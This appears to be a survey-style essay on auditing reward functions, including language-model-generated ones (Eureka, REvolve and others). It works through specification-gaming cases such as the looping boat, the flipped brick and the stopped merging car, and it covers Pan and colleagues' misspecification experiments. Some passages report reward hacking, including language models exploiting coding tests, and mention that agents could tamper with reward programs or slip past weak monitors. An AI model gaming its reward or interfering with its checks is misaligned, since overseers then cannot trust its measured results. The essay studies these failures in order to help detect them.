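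The indifference test also works for a patient with a 50% chance of survival under the guidelines, if we ignore the smaller terms. Following the guidelines has an expected score of 0. Breaking them scores 0.5 if the patient lives and −2 if the patient dies, because the limit cuts off the rest of the penalty. The expected scores are equal when breaking the guidelines gives an 80% chance of survival. An agent maximizing this reward would therefore reject a treatment that broke the guidelines but raised this patient's chances from 50% to 75%. That may be sensible if the guidelines are reliable and the simulated patients are not. A doctor should judge that, and could do so without reading the formula.

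The shaping check finds a less obvious problem in the lactate term. At each step, the reward adds −2 × tanh(change in lactate), using the same flattening function as the block program to stop large changes from outweighing survival. But flattening also makes the penalty for one sharp rise smaller than the combined reward for several small falls of the same total size. If lactate rises by 2 units in one step and falls by 0.5 in each of the next four, it ends where it began, but the reward gains about 1.8 points before scaling. An agent may never be able to control lactate this precisely, but an auditor can see from one line of the formula that the term is not potential-based. The organ-failure term, which depends on each change in the score, has no tanh and cancels out over a round trip.

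*medR* (2026), which also covers sepsis treatment, argues against using survival as the reward. In intensive care records, strong patients may survive poor treatment and very ill patients may die despite the best care, so an agent rewarded for survival can misjudge which treatments help. The paper's reward is based on improvements in the patient's condition instead, and mortality is used separately to judge the results.

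This seems to contradict Knox and colleagues' advice to reward outcomes and not methods. But they also advise keeping shaping separate from the true objective, and *medR* does something similar by reserving mortality for evaluation. An auditor can then compare the two. *medR* plots total reward against the probability of death, on the reasoning that a valid reward should be higher where death is less likely.

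With real patient records, the auditor doesn't have to imagine revealing trajectories, but the records contain only treatments that doctors gave. A downward slope could also arise because healthier patients collect more reward whatever their treatment. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves a related limit for learned reward models. It constructs four cases with identical rewards, so every score that an auditor could calculate from those rewards on a fixed set of examples is also identical. The cases differ only in the reference policy, from which training starts. Yet the change to the reward that the paper studies improves true performance in some cases and worsens it in others.

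## Experiments in which language models write reward code

Language models now write many of the reward programs used in robotics research. Most published methods have the model propose several programs, train an agent on each, and keep the program whose agent performs best. No one has to read the programs at any point in this process.

### How Eureka writes and selects rewards

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, set the pattern for most later work. Their system, Eureka, uses GPT-4, one of the strongest language models of its time, and searches for a reward as follows:

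1. A script extracts the part of the simulator's source code that calculates the state variables. GPT-4 receives this code, a description of the task and some general advice on writing rewards.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs. Each one returns the total reward and the value of every separate term.
3. The system trains one agent on each program that runs without errors.
4. A task metric, such as a robot's running speed, scores the agents. The program that produced the best agent wins the round.
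5. GPT-4 receives the winning program and a log of how the metric and each reward term changed during training. It then writes 16 new versions.

Each search generates 80 programs over five rounds. Ma and colleagues ran five searches for each of 29 simulated robot tasks, which makes 11,600 programs in total. Reading them all at five minutes each would take nearly 1,000 hours. A reviewer could read only the winning programs, but an agent will already have trained on each of them.

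Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because Eureka matched or exceeded the experts on 24 of 29 tasks (all nine in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other).

The training settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards, which gave the experts an advantage. But Eureka had up to 400 attempts per task, and it selected its rewards using the same metric as the final comparison. The result is good evidence that the search finds rewards that score well on a given metric, but it doesn't show whether the metric captures what people want.

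Ma and colleagues experimented with a simulated humanoid whose task was to run as fast as possible. In one version, a person's written comments on the robot's behaviour replaced the automatic log used in the ordinary search. Twenty students compared videos of the robots from the two versions. Fifteen preferred the robot trained with human feedback, although it scored 5.58 on the paper's speed measure and the other scored 7.53.

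### Generated rewards compared with expert ones

An auditor might check a generated reward by comparing it with one that an expert wrote for the same task. Ma and colleagues made this comparison for the nine tasks in the first benchmark. They calculated both rewards for each transition that occurred during training and measured the correlation. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the expert's, and the correlation tended to be lower on harder tasks. A few correlated negatively and still produced much better agents than the expert's rewards did.

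Ma and colleagues see this as evidence that Eureka finds new ways to design rewards. It also means that an auditor who rejected programs for disagreeing with the expert's would reject some of the best ones. But two rewards with a low correlation can still have the same optimal policy, because potential-based shaping can lower the correlation without changing which policy is optimal. Ma and colleagues did not remove shaping before computing the correlation, whereas the EPIC distance removes it before comparing rewards.

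One negatively correlated program is easy to understand. It trains a robot arm to open a drawer, and it adds three terms:

1 / (1 + 20 × hand distance) + exp(−20 × total finger distance) + exp(20 × drawer opening)

Each of the first two terms is at most 1. The last is 1 when the drawer is closed, about 55 when the opening is 0.2, and about 2,440 at 0.39, the threshold for success. A reader can conclude that opening the drawer is almost all that matters and that the robot loses very little reward by letting go of the handle once the drawer is open. As with the block program, the reader still needs to know whether success ends the episode.

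Another negatively correlated program looks wrong. The task is to turn an object in a robot hand to a target orientation. The simulator represents each orientation as four numbers, and reversing all four signs gives the same orientation. When the signs of the object's numbers match the target's, the program's orientation factor is 1 both at the target and half a turn away from it.

The part of the program that deals with the fingers has a similar problem. Suppose the object is at the target, with matching signs. The reward is 0.41 if all the fingertips are 9 cm from the object's centre, but 0.5 if they are all out of reach. A careful reader would probably reject this program, yet it scored 1.45 on a scale where the task metric used as a reward scores 0 and the expert's reward scores 1.

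The explanation is probably outside the printed code. For this task, Ma and colleagues added the success bonus from the expert's reward to every generated reward to make the comparison fair. The bonus may have specified which orientation the agent should reach, while the generated terms only had to help it learn. An auditor who read only the printed program would have missed the bonus.

Generated code can also look better than it is. Ma and colleagues print two reward programs for the same block-pushing task side by side, one written by an expert and one by Eureka. The expert's program is full of disabled lines left over from earlier attempts, while Ma and colleagues call Eureka's "clean and interpretable". But the task has two blocks, each with its own goal. Eureka's program uses the position of only one object and rewards that object's closeness to both goals, so it appears to ignore the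 second block. The problem is easier to notice because the code is tidy, but only for someone who compares the code with the task description.

### Where people take part

Other methods involve people at different points. Language to Rewards, an earlier method that Ma and colleagues rebuilt for comparison, requires the most human work in advance. People define a fixed set of reward terms and a template for describing motions. One language model fills in the template, and another turns the result into code that calls those terms.

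The resulting programs are very easy to check. The one for the running humanoid has three lines, which set a torso height of 1.1, a speed of 3.6 and an angle to the target of 0. The speed term penalises speeds above 3.6 as well as below it, so a reader can see before training that the program discourages running faster than 3.6, even though the task is to run as fast as possible. Training with this program did no better than training on the task metric alone.

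Text2Reward gives the language model more freedom by having it write a complete program. Xie and colleagues run the code and return any error messages to the model for correction, which reduced the share of programs with errors from 10% to almost none. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, agents trained on the generated rewards did about as well as agents trained on expert rewards, or better. Xie and colleagues consider it an advantage that users can suggest changes without knowing how to program, but this also means that a user's approval is not a check of the code.

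In REvolve, people's preferences replace the task metric. Hazra and colleagues generated 16 reward programs in each of seven generations. In each generation, ten people each compared 20 pairs of videos, making 1,400 comparisons in all. The system converted their choices into scores using the Elo method from chess. People also ticked boxes for what was good or bad about the behaviour, and GPT-4 received this feedback along with the programs it was to change or combine.

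A separate group of people judged videos of the final agents. For driving, the REvolve agent had an Elo score of 1575, compared with 1586 for a human driver and 1397 for an agent trained on an expert-written reward. This is a strong result for the behaviour in the videos, but the judges had no information about what the reward would favour in other situations.

CARD, the framework by Sun and colleagues that produced the Lift Cube log in the first section, uses recorded attempts to test whether a reward ranks success above failure. The test covers what the program computes, but it is automated. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 watches videos of the trained agents, scores each step of the task and revises the reward accordingly.

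| Method | What guides selection or revision | Does the process require a person to read the generated code? |
|---|---|---|
| Language to Rewards | A template and terms that people wrote in advance | No, but people wrote the terms |
| Text2Reward | A user's comments on videos | No |
| Eureka | A task metric and training log | No |
| REvolve | People's choices between videos | No |
| CARD | Recorded attempts and training results | No |
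| Reward Design Agent | A language model's analysis of videos | No |

People did read some of the code. Ma and colleagues discuss examples in their appendix, and in one case, the session with human feedback on the running humanoid, reading changed a reward during the experiment. The robot first learned to move by squat jumps, then by walking with its torso very low, then by hopping on one foot. Each time, the person noticed the problem only after training and asked for a new reward.

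The next comment was about the code. GPT-4 had dropped a penalty for a low torso while making other changes, and the person asked GPT-4 to restore it. Comparing two versions of a program is much easier than working out everything an agent might do under one of them. This suggests that even a brief review of each round's changes could be useful.

That review missed an error in `feet_off_ground`, a term that was supposed to penalise jumping and was in the reward from the second version onwards. The term checks whether entries 54 and 55 in the list of state variables are zero. According to the simulator code that Ma and colleagues print, these entries are the forces on two joints, and the force sensor readings start at entry 75.

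The term also adds up these zeros across every robot training in parallel and subtracts the total from each robot's reward, so a robot can lose points because of other robots' readings. The person giving feedback didn't mention this, and the term was still in the last version. To find the mistake, a reader has to count through the list of state variables and know how the summing function works when an argument is missing.

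### A generated driving reward, term by term

Hazra and colleagues print the best driving reward that REvolve found. The car is supposed to drive for 1,000 steps without crashing, stay near the centre of the road, steer smoothly and keep its speed between 9 and 10.5 metres per second. This condensed version does the same calculation:

```python
def reward(speed, collision, off_centre, steering):
    if collision:
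        total = -100
    elif speed < 4.5:
        total = -10
    else:
        score = -1
        if 9.0 <= speed <= 10.5:
            score = 1 - abs(speed - 9.75) / 1.75
        total = 2.0 / (1 + exp(-score / 0.5))
        total += 1.0 * exp(-off_centre / 0.1)
        total += 0.5 * exp(-std(steering) / 0.1)
    return clip(total, -1, 1)
```

The reward has five terms, for collisions, driving too slowly, speed, lane position and smooth steering. The last three have weights of 2, 1 and 0.5, and each has a "temperature" that sets how quickly it responds to a change. The speed term uses an S-shaped curve, and the lane and steering terms use exponentials that shrink as the car drifts or its steering varies. The final line limits the total to between −1 and 1.

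The program's final line removes the difference between the penalties for a collision and for slow driving, as the table shows. The penalties are set at 100 and 10, so a reader who looks first at the largest constants may conclude that the program treats a crash as ten times as bad as a slow step.

| What the car is doing | Total before the limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 9.75 m/s, centred, steady steering | 3.26 | 1 |
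| 9.75 m/s, 1 m off centre, erratic steering | 1.79 | 1 |
| 6 m/s, centred, steady steering | 1.74 | 1 |
| 6 m/s, 1 m off centre, steady steering | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 4 m/s | −10 | −1 |
| Colliding | −100 | −1 |

At the target speed, the speed term is at least 1.5, so the total reaches the limit whatever the other two terms are. A car that weaves a metre off centre at that speed gets the same reward as one that drives perfectly. A slower car can also get the full reward by staying centred. The limit probably comes from the prompt's suggestion to keep rewards within a fixed range such as −1 to 1.

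As with the published driving rewards, crashing lowers the return mainly because the episode ends and the car forfeits later reward. Hazra and colleagues used γ = 0.99, so a long drive at 1 point per step returns about 100, which is enough to make safe driving better than crashing. But staying below 4.5 m/s for a whole episode returns about −100 if nothing else ends it, while crashing immediately returns −1. The reward therefore fails Knox and colleagues' test, which compares a crashed car with a parked one.

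The same problem affects a moving car that needs to stop, for example to let an animal cross. Suppose that driving on has a probability q of causing a crash, while stopping for n steps avoids it. If we ignore the time needed to slow down and speed up, and the end of the episode is far away, the two returns are:

driving on: 100(1 − q) − q

stopping: 200 × 0.99ⁿ − 100

These are equal when q = 200(1 − 0.99ⁿ) / 101.

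| Steps spent stopped | Crash risk at which stopping becomes worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 70 | About 100% |

If the car would have to wait for more than 70 steps, even a guaranteed crash has a higher return than stopping. Removing the limit on the total would not solve this. The car would then lose 10 points for each stopped step, and a car that is driving perfectly would need a crash risk of about 30% to justify a ten-step stop.

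Before training, a reader could have worked all of this out from the code, the discount factor and the rule that a collision ends the episode. The calculation does not show how often the simulator puts the car in a situation where it has to stop, or whether slowing down while staying above 4.5 m/s would avoid the danger.

The reader also cannot predict how well the trained car keeps to its lane. At the target speed, lane position makes no difference to the reward, so many different policies, including ones that weave, earn the same reward. But the agent scored 0.84 on a separate metric that gives equal weight to speed and closeness to the intended path. Since neither part can exceed 1, closeness must have averaged at least 0.68, and a reader who expected this agent to weave would have been wrong. The agent may have learned to stay close to the path partly from the lane term early in training,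 when the car was often outside the target speed range, and partly from avoiding obstacles.

### What selection by score keeps

A search like Eureka's does not favor correct explanations or well-named variables, because neither affects how the agent behaves. It can keep a wrong term if the term does no measurable harm, or if the rest of the program makes up for it.

The programs that Ma and colleagues and Hazra and colleagues print include three examples of the same mistake. In each, the program subtracts an exponential that gets smaller as the unwanted behaviour gets worse. These are the sizes of the penalties:

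| Task | What the term should discourage | Penalty for a small deviation | Penalty for a larger one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning an object in a robot hand (Eureka) | Spinning it faster than 5 | 0.37 at 5.1 | 0.007 at 5.5 |
| Running humanoid (REvolve) | Torso height outside 1 to 2 m | 0.61 at 1 m | 0.37 at 0.5 m |
| Opening a door with a robot hand (REvolve) | Keeping the palm away from the handle | 0.99 at 10 cm | 0.90 at 1 m |

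Both REvolve programs were the best the method found for their tasks. The mistakes in these programs may not have mattered much. The humanoid's episode ends when it falls, so it can't collect reward by staying on the ground. Opening the door earns a bonus of 100, far more than the hand could gain by staying away from the handle.

In the Eureka example, the score rose from 9.29 to 10.43 after GPT-4 added the faulty penalty. GPT-4's explanation describes it as a penalty for large angular velocities. A reader who relied on this description would approve the term, but trying two speeds in the formula would reveal the error in a minute. Prompts in both projects suggest using exponentials, so it would be sensible to check any similar program for this mistake.

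The higher score doesn't show that the faulty penalty helped. To save computing time, Eureka trains only one agent on each candidate program, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge makes the scores noisy. If 16 equally good programs each get one noisy score, the highest will be about 1.8 standard deviations above the average by luck alone, assuming normally distributed noise. GPT-4 then builds on that program, including any terms that didn't contribute to its score. Each final reward gets five new training runs, which make its score more reliable but don't remove unnecessary terms.

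The advice in the prompts could also lead GPT-4 to weaken or remove safety terms. If a term's value hardly changes during training, the prompts for both methods suggest rescaling, rewriting or discarding it. This makes sense for a shaping term that the agent can't learn from. But a penalty for a rare accident might stay at zero throughout training, either because the agent avoids the accident or because the accident never had a chance to happen, and the log would look the same as for a useless term. In one example from Eureka, GPT-4 discarded a term because all its logged values were zero, although that term was for tracking, not safety.

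Selection by score can also fix mistakes that people have missed. Once both hands are close enough to the handles, the expert reward for pouring from a kettle into a bucket adds 0.5 minus twice the distance between the spout and the bucket. This is negative if the distance is more than 0.25, so the robot can lose reward by getting its hands into position. In the training log, the left hand's average distance from its handle usually stayed just outside the range where this term applies.

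Eureka's revision changed the 0.5 to 1 and multiplied the term by 5, among other adjustments. The success rate rose from 11% to 91%. GPT-4's explanation mentions that the term's value was small, but not that it could penalize the robot for getting into position. The search improved the reward without anyone identifying this flaw, though a person could have found it by reading the original formula carefully.

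### Success without following the instructions

Lee and colleagues provide the clearest measurements of unintended behaviour under generated rewards. They compared their Reward Design Agent with Eureka on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four simulated humanoid robot tasks from HumanoidBench. Both methods used GPT-5, the same amount of computation and three training seeds per task.

Each benchmark has its own test of success, such as whether a package reaches its destination. To measure whether the robot had followed the instructions, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate five videos of each trained agent's behaviour, four times per video, on a five-point scale. They converted the average rating to a score between 0 and 1, which they call alignment.

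| Benchmark | Reward | Success | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill | Reward Design Agent | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| ManiSkill | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| ManiSkill | Expert-written | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| HumanoidBench | Reward Design Agent | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| HumanoidBench | Eureka | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| HumanoidBench | Expert-written | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The last row uses values from the paper's chart. The paper's text instead gives 0.08 for success and 0.25 for alignment, but both pairs are much lower than the results for generated rewards.

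On the harder benchmark, Eureka succeeded more often but followed the instructions less well. In one task, the humanoid was supposed to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a goal. Under Eureka's reward, it threw the package instead, and passed the success test because the package reached the goal.

Reward Design Agent had a similar problem at first. The robot moved the package to the goal by leaning its torso against it, without proper contact from its hands. GPT-5 identified this from the video and the values of the reward terms, then multiplied the reward for moving the package forward by a measure of contact from both hands. Alignment rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over five rounds, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

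This repair is easy to understand from the code. In the earlier program, the robot could earn the forward-motion term without using both hands. In the new one, that term is zero unless both hands are in contact. An auditor who compared the original program with the instruction could have asked what would happen if the robot pushed with another part of its body, without needing to predict that it would use its torso.

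The video analysis seems to account for most of the improvement. In a test on one task from each benchmark, adding it to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. Then dividing the task into steps raised alignment only to 0.84, but success to 1.

These alignment scores depend on GPT-4.1's judgement of videos of the results. GPT-5 had revised the rewards after watching videos too, so both models could have overlooked the same problem. The harder benchmark also had only four tasks. But throwing the package clearly failed to follow the instruction, whatever the exact score.

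Hazra and colleagues give another example of a metric that hides poor behaviour. They trained new driving agents with REvolve's best reward in a simulator environment with heavier traffic. The agents lasted an average of 135 steps out of 1,000, while a human driver completed all 1,000. Episodes end early when the car collides or breaks the speed limits. Yet the agents scored 0.68 on the hand-written driving metric, close to the human's 0.75.

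Hazra and colleagues suggest that the agents' vision system sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars, so the reward may not have caused the crashes. Agents trained on the expert's reward did worse, lasting only 71 steps. But a search that selected rewards using this metric could easily keep one whose agents crashed early. An audit of generated rewards therefore has to include the metric used to select them.

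Language models might be able to help with such audits by reading the code themselves. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model could diagnose problems in its proposed rewards before training, mainly to avoid wasting computing time, but they leave this for future work. The published programs would be a good starting point for testing whether a reviewing model can find the shrinking penalties, the ignored block and the misread joint forces without being told about them. Some of the programs would have to be sound, as in a test of human reviewers.

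## Exploits found after training in reward code that looked correct

Most of the mistakes in Eureka's and REvolve's programs did no visible harm. In the cases below, an agent earned reward from the mistake, and people discovered it from the agent's behaviour rather than the code. All of these rewards were explicit formulas or programs, so we can ask what a reader would have needed to know to predict each exploit.

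### Seven exploits and what gave them away

| Case | Reward | Intent | What the agent did | What gave it away | What an auditor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, 1998 | A bonus for riding towards the goal | Ride to the goal | Rode in circles | Its path | Arithmetic on the reward |
| Humanoid and package, 2026 | A term for moving the package forward | Push the package by hand | Leaned its torso on the package | A language model's review of videos and reward values | Arithmetic on the reward |
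| Boat race, 2016 | Game score, earned by hitting targets | Finish the race quickly | Circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets | Its route | The environment's dynamics |
| Highway merge, 2022 | Average speed of the cars | Short commutes | Stopped before merging | A separate measure of commute time | The environment's dynamics |
| Held brick, 2017 | Points for grasping a brick, more for stacking it | Stack the brick | Never stacked it | Its behaviour while the researchers designed the reward | The environment's dynamics |
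| Riverraid, 2022 | Surviving with little shooting | Score points in the game | Froze the plane at the start | A high reward for a plane that never moved | A simulator bug |
| Flipped brick, 2017 | Points for a brick 3 cm above the table | Grasp and lift the brick | Turned the brick over | Its behaviour while the researchers designed the reward | What a variable measures |

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately wrote incorrect rewards for the merge task and Riverraid to study how agents would behave, but they did not plan the simulator bug.

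### What an auditor would have needed

Any exploit looks obvious once someone has described it, so a fairer test is whether an auditor with no hints would have found it using a check they apply to every reward.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated bicycle to balance and then to ride to a goal. By their account, which Klassen quotes, it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Far from the goal, it collected a bonus on the half of each circle that headed roughly towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half. An auditor can find this flaw by the same check of adding up the shaping reward around a closed loop, which requires no knowledge of bicycles. As with the checkpoint program, a positive total is a warning of a possible exploit, but the agent won't necessarily learn it.

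This check is routine now, but it wasn't in 1998, a year before Ng, Harada and Russell published the potential-based form.

The package case comes from experiments by Lee and colleagues. An auditor could have found the gap just by comparing the reward with the instruction. To do this routinely, an auditor would take each requirement in the instruction and look for a reward term that would fall if the robot ignored it. This check would also flag many gaps that never matter.

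OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, with the game's own score as the reward. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but it still scored 20% higher on average than human players, so anyone who checked only the score would have thought the training had succeeded.

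A reader could have noticed that the score gave no points for progress around the course, but that alone doesn't show the reward is flawed. If the targets never came back, a boat could keep scoring only by travelling further along the course, so the score would be a reasonable substitute for racing. The exploit depends on how soon the targets return and how close together they are, which an auditor would have to learn from the game.

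*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the targets as badly designed shaping, which would make the boat the same kind of failure as the bicycle. But according to OpenAI, players scored in the game by hitting targets, and the researchers had not added this reward as a hint. The auditor had no separate task reward to compare with the game score.

Pan and colleagues cite similar exploits in other games. Agents in three Atari games looped to collect small repeated rewards, and hiding agents in a hide-and-seek simulation ran away endlessly until the designers penalised leaving the play area. Kotaku describes an agent in the arcade game Q*bert that kept luring enemies off a cliff and dying with them, because this earned points and an extra life.

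For the highway merge, a short calculation shows which facts are missing from the code. Suppose N cars are on the highway and one more is waiting to join. If it stays where it is, the others travel at speed v, and the average over all the cars is Nv / (N + 1). If it merges, suppose every car travels at v − d. Staying put gives the higher average when

d > v / (N + 1)

With 20 cars on the highway, merging has to slow the traffic by only about 5%. An auditor could derive this condition from the reward formula, but d depends on how the simulated drivers react when another car pulls in.

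The two brick cases come from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017), which describes training a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. It reports that one agent would not stack the bricks because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. An auditor would need to know how long that gap was to judge whether stacking would have earned the agent more reward overall.

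The published reward gives at most 0.5 for holding the brick near the stacking site and 1 for a finished stack. Popov and colleagues describe returns above 100, in episodes of 150 steps, as reliable stacking, so the agent must receive these amounts at every step. With 100 steps left and no discounting, holding the brick earns at most 50, while stacking it after k steps without reward earns 100 − k. Stacking therefore earns more if the gap is shorter than 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, which seems long for putting down a brick. The agent may have trained under different weights, or it may have lost the holding reward when it let go during training and never reached the stacking reward. In the second case, an auditor could have correctly approved the reward and the agent would still have failed.

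Probably no one could have predicted the Riverraid exploit by reading the reward code. In this Atari game, a plane flies along a river and shoots at enemies. Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents triggered a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level while the simulator continued to run. A reader might have noticed that the reward didn't require the plane to go anywhere, but without the bug this did no harm. Larger agents generally shot less, survived longer and scored more points in the game, as the researchers wanted.

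Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argue that such problems come from a false assumption about the environment, so they can also arise outside simulators. For instance, a system that directs real traffic might find a security flaw in the routing software.

Sometimes there is no simulator code to inspect. A discussion of Krakovna's 2018 list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, describes an agent that trained inside a learned model of a game and found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from ever shooting.

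Popov and colleagues' reward table counts the brick as grasped if it is at least 3 cm above the tabletop, "which is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". During the design work, an agent earned a grasping reward by flipping the brick, because the program measured the brick's height from the wrong point. Turning a brick upside down raises its underside by the height of the brick, even if the arm isn't holding it.

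An auditor who trusted the variable's name would have found nothing wrong. Looking up each variable's definition is a routine check and would have shown which point the program used, but the auditor would still have had to think of turning the brick over. The assumption printed beside the threshold makes that easier, because an auditor can look for cases where it fails. The block program from the first section relies on a similar assumption, since its success test never checks the grasp.

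Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed the System* (2018) describes an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to produce fast-moving creatures but produced very tall ones that reached high speeds by falling over. The designers wanted creatures that could travel, but their measure of speed also counted falling.

### Nine wrong rewards and agents of different ability

These cases don't show how often flawed rewards lead to exploits, or whether better agents find more exploits. Krakovna and colleagues argued that a very good learning algorithm might find an intricate solution that a worse one would miss. Pan and colleagues tested this by training agents of different ability on rewards that the researchers knew were wrong.

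The experiments used four environments. In the traffic simulation, the agent controls the acceleration of some cars, while the others follow a model of human drivers. In the COVID simulation, it tightens or loosens social-distancing rules, which have five levels, for a population based on data from Austin, Texas. The third is the Atari game Riverraid. In the fourth, the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, using glucose readings that arrive every five minutes.

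Pan and colleagues trained each agent on a flawed reward, the proxy, and scored its behaviour with a reward they defined as the true one. The table shows how the results changed as they enlarged the agent's neural network.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
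| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Gives too little weight to health | No | No |
| COVID | Omits political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

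Four of the nine flaws did no damage in this test. Wrong weights did harm less often than wrong measurements. Four of the proxies measured the right outcomes but gave them the wrong relative weights, and one of these led to a fall in true reward. The other five measured something different, or measured the right outcome in too few places, and four of them led to a fall. Nine examples are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest checking what each term measures before debating its weight.

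In the highway merge, smaller networks merged the car into traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped the car instead. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute time because the people in the stopped car never arrived. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, meaning that at some level of ability the agent switches to a different kind of behaviour and the true reward drops sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted this change.

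Besides network size, the researchers varied three other measures of ability: how long an agent trained, how precisely it could act and how well it could observe its environment. One of the supposedly harmless flaws, giving too little weight to smooth movement in Riverraid, did no damage as networks grew. But when an agent trained for longer, the true reward rose with the proxy at first and then fell.

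In the traffic simulation, more precise control of the cars' acceleration lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same. More COVID testing, which gave the agent better information, slightly lowered the true reward with no clear effect on the proxy. Someone who monitored only the proxy reward would have missed both declines.

Two of the five failures depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In one, a COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as worse because strict rules without visible illness could cause unrest, but many public-health officials might prefer its policy.

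The insulin case is similar. The larger network reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues assumed $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, so avoiding one visit would pay for about 4,200 units. Even so, the larger network's treatment cost more overall. A patient who pays for insulin may object to this, while a patient with good insurance may not. An auditor can't tell from the code whose preference counts and would have to ask. The stopped car in the merge is a much clearer failure, since hardly anyone would defend it.

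### Later evidence on ability

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) states that a gap between proxy and true reward often shows up as a sharp transition, but the experiment it cites for this used a learned reward model. Pan and colleagues' comparison still appears to be the main controlled evidence on hand-written reward programs.

More recent work suggests that an agent's ability is not the only factor in whether it exploits a flaw. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that getting models to exploit coding tests through reinforcement learning was harder than the researchers expected. They suspect that one family of language models, Qwen 3, tends not to apply exploits learned on one problem to others. When they trained models directly on examples, another family, GPT-OSS, learned to exploit tests much more readily. An auditor therefore can't assume that two agents of similar ability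 will respond to the same flaw in the same way.

### A reward that passes with a weak agent

Designers often test a reward on a small agent before a long training run. Good behavior in this test is weak evidence that the reward is correct, because the agent may have been unable to find the exploit. In the merge simulation, a small network would have passed the test with the same reward that later led a larger network to stop the car.

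Comparing the reward with recorded behaviour has a similar weakness. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 trajectories from each agent, first less than 1% of the way through training and then at the point of highest proxy reward. Most correlations were positive, even for some proxies that agents went on to exploit, and they were higher early in training. A designer who ranked only trajectories from barely trained agents could easily get a reassuring alignment coefficient.

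An advantage of reading the reward is that the conclusion can still hold when the agent improves. A reader who works out which behaviour gives the highest average speed has already considered the strongest possible agent. But a reader who misses that behaviour because they checked only the five possibilities they thought of has, in effect, tested the reward against a weak agent.

Pan and colleagues found that changing any one of an agent's network size, training length, action precision or observation quality could lower the true reward without any change to the code. An audit should therefore record which agent it covers, including these properties. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several proposals to reduce the risk from a misspecified objective by limiting how strongly an agent optimises it. Such a limit would also let an auditor approve a reward up to a stated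 level of ability.

Outside a simulator, a capable agent might also interfere with the reward program or the measurements it receives. Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers commonly assume the agent can't affect the specification of its task. An audit before training relies on the same assumption, because it covers only the program the auditor read.

Monitoring the trained agent may catch some of what an audit misses, but the simple methods that Pan and colleagues tried were unreliable. Each method compared an agent's choices with those of a smaller agent that people had judged acceptable. A method's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen bad agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. One method scored 88% on the COVID simulation and 57% on the traffic proxy that measured speed only near the merge. Another scored 89% on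 a traffic bottleneck and 45% on COVID. Every method scored below 60% on at least one task, and a designer would not have known in advance which method to trust.

### The rewards that never became stories

Of the seven exploits in the first table, an auditor with the code, the instruction and the definitions of the variables had a fair chance of catching three: the bicycle, the package and the flipped brick. This is very weak evidence of how often audits would succeed, because people publish exploits that are surprising or funny, and nobody counts the rewards that someone read, corrected and then used without trouble. If a colleague had noticed in time that the brick's height was measured at the wrong point, they could have fixed it in a minute, and probably no one would have written about it.

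*Specification gaming examples in AI*, the best-known collection, makes this selection explicit. It combined examples from several older lists and invited readers to submit more. It includes only behaviour that is clearly a hack, not solutions that are merely poor, so the held brick might not have qualified. By 2020 it had about 60 examples, and public attention had brought in new submissions. The number of entries therefore depends partly on publicity, and there is no count of all the rewards people have tried.

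The collection leaves out the corrected rewards, which makes reading the code look less useful than it is. It also leaves out exploits that nobody noticed, which makes flawed rewards look rarer than they are. Unnoticed exploits may be common where the designer judges success by the reward itself. People noticed the boat's exploit because its behaviour looked so odd on screen, but a car that brakes slightly too late might never attract attention.

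A retelling of an exploit can also describe the reward differently from the original report. Krakovna and colleagues say the agent that flipped the brick exploited a stacking reward based on the height of the brick's underside, while Popov and colleagues call it a grasping reward. This difference changes which line of code an auditor should have questioned. Few of these reports print the code that the agent trained on.

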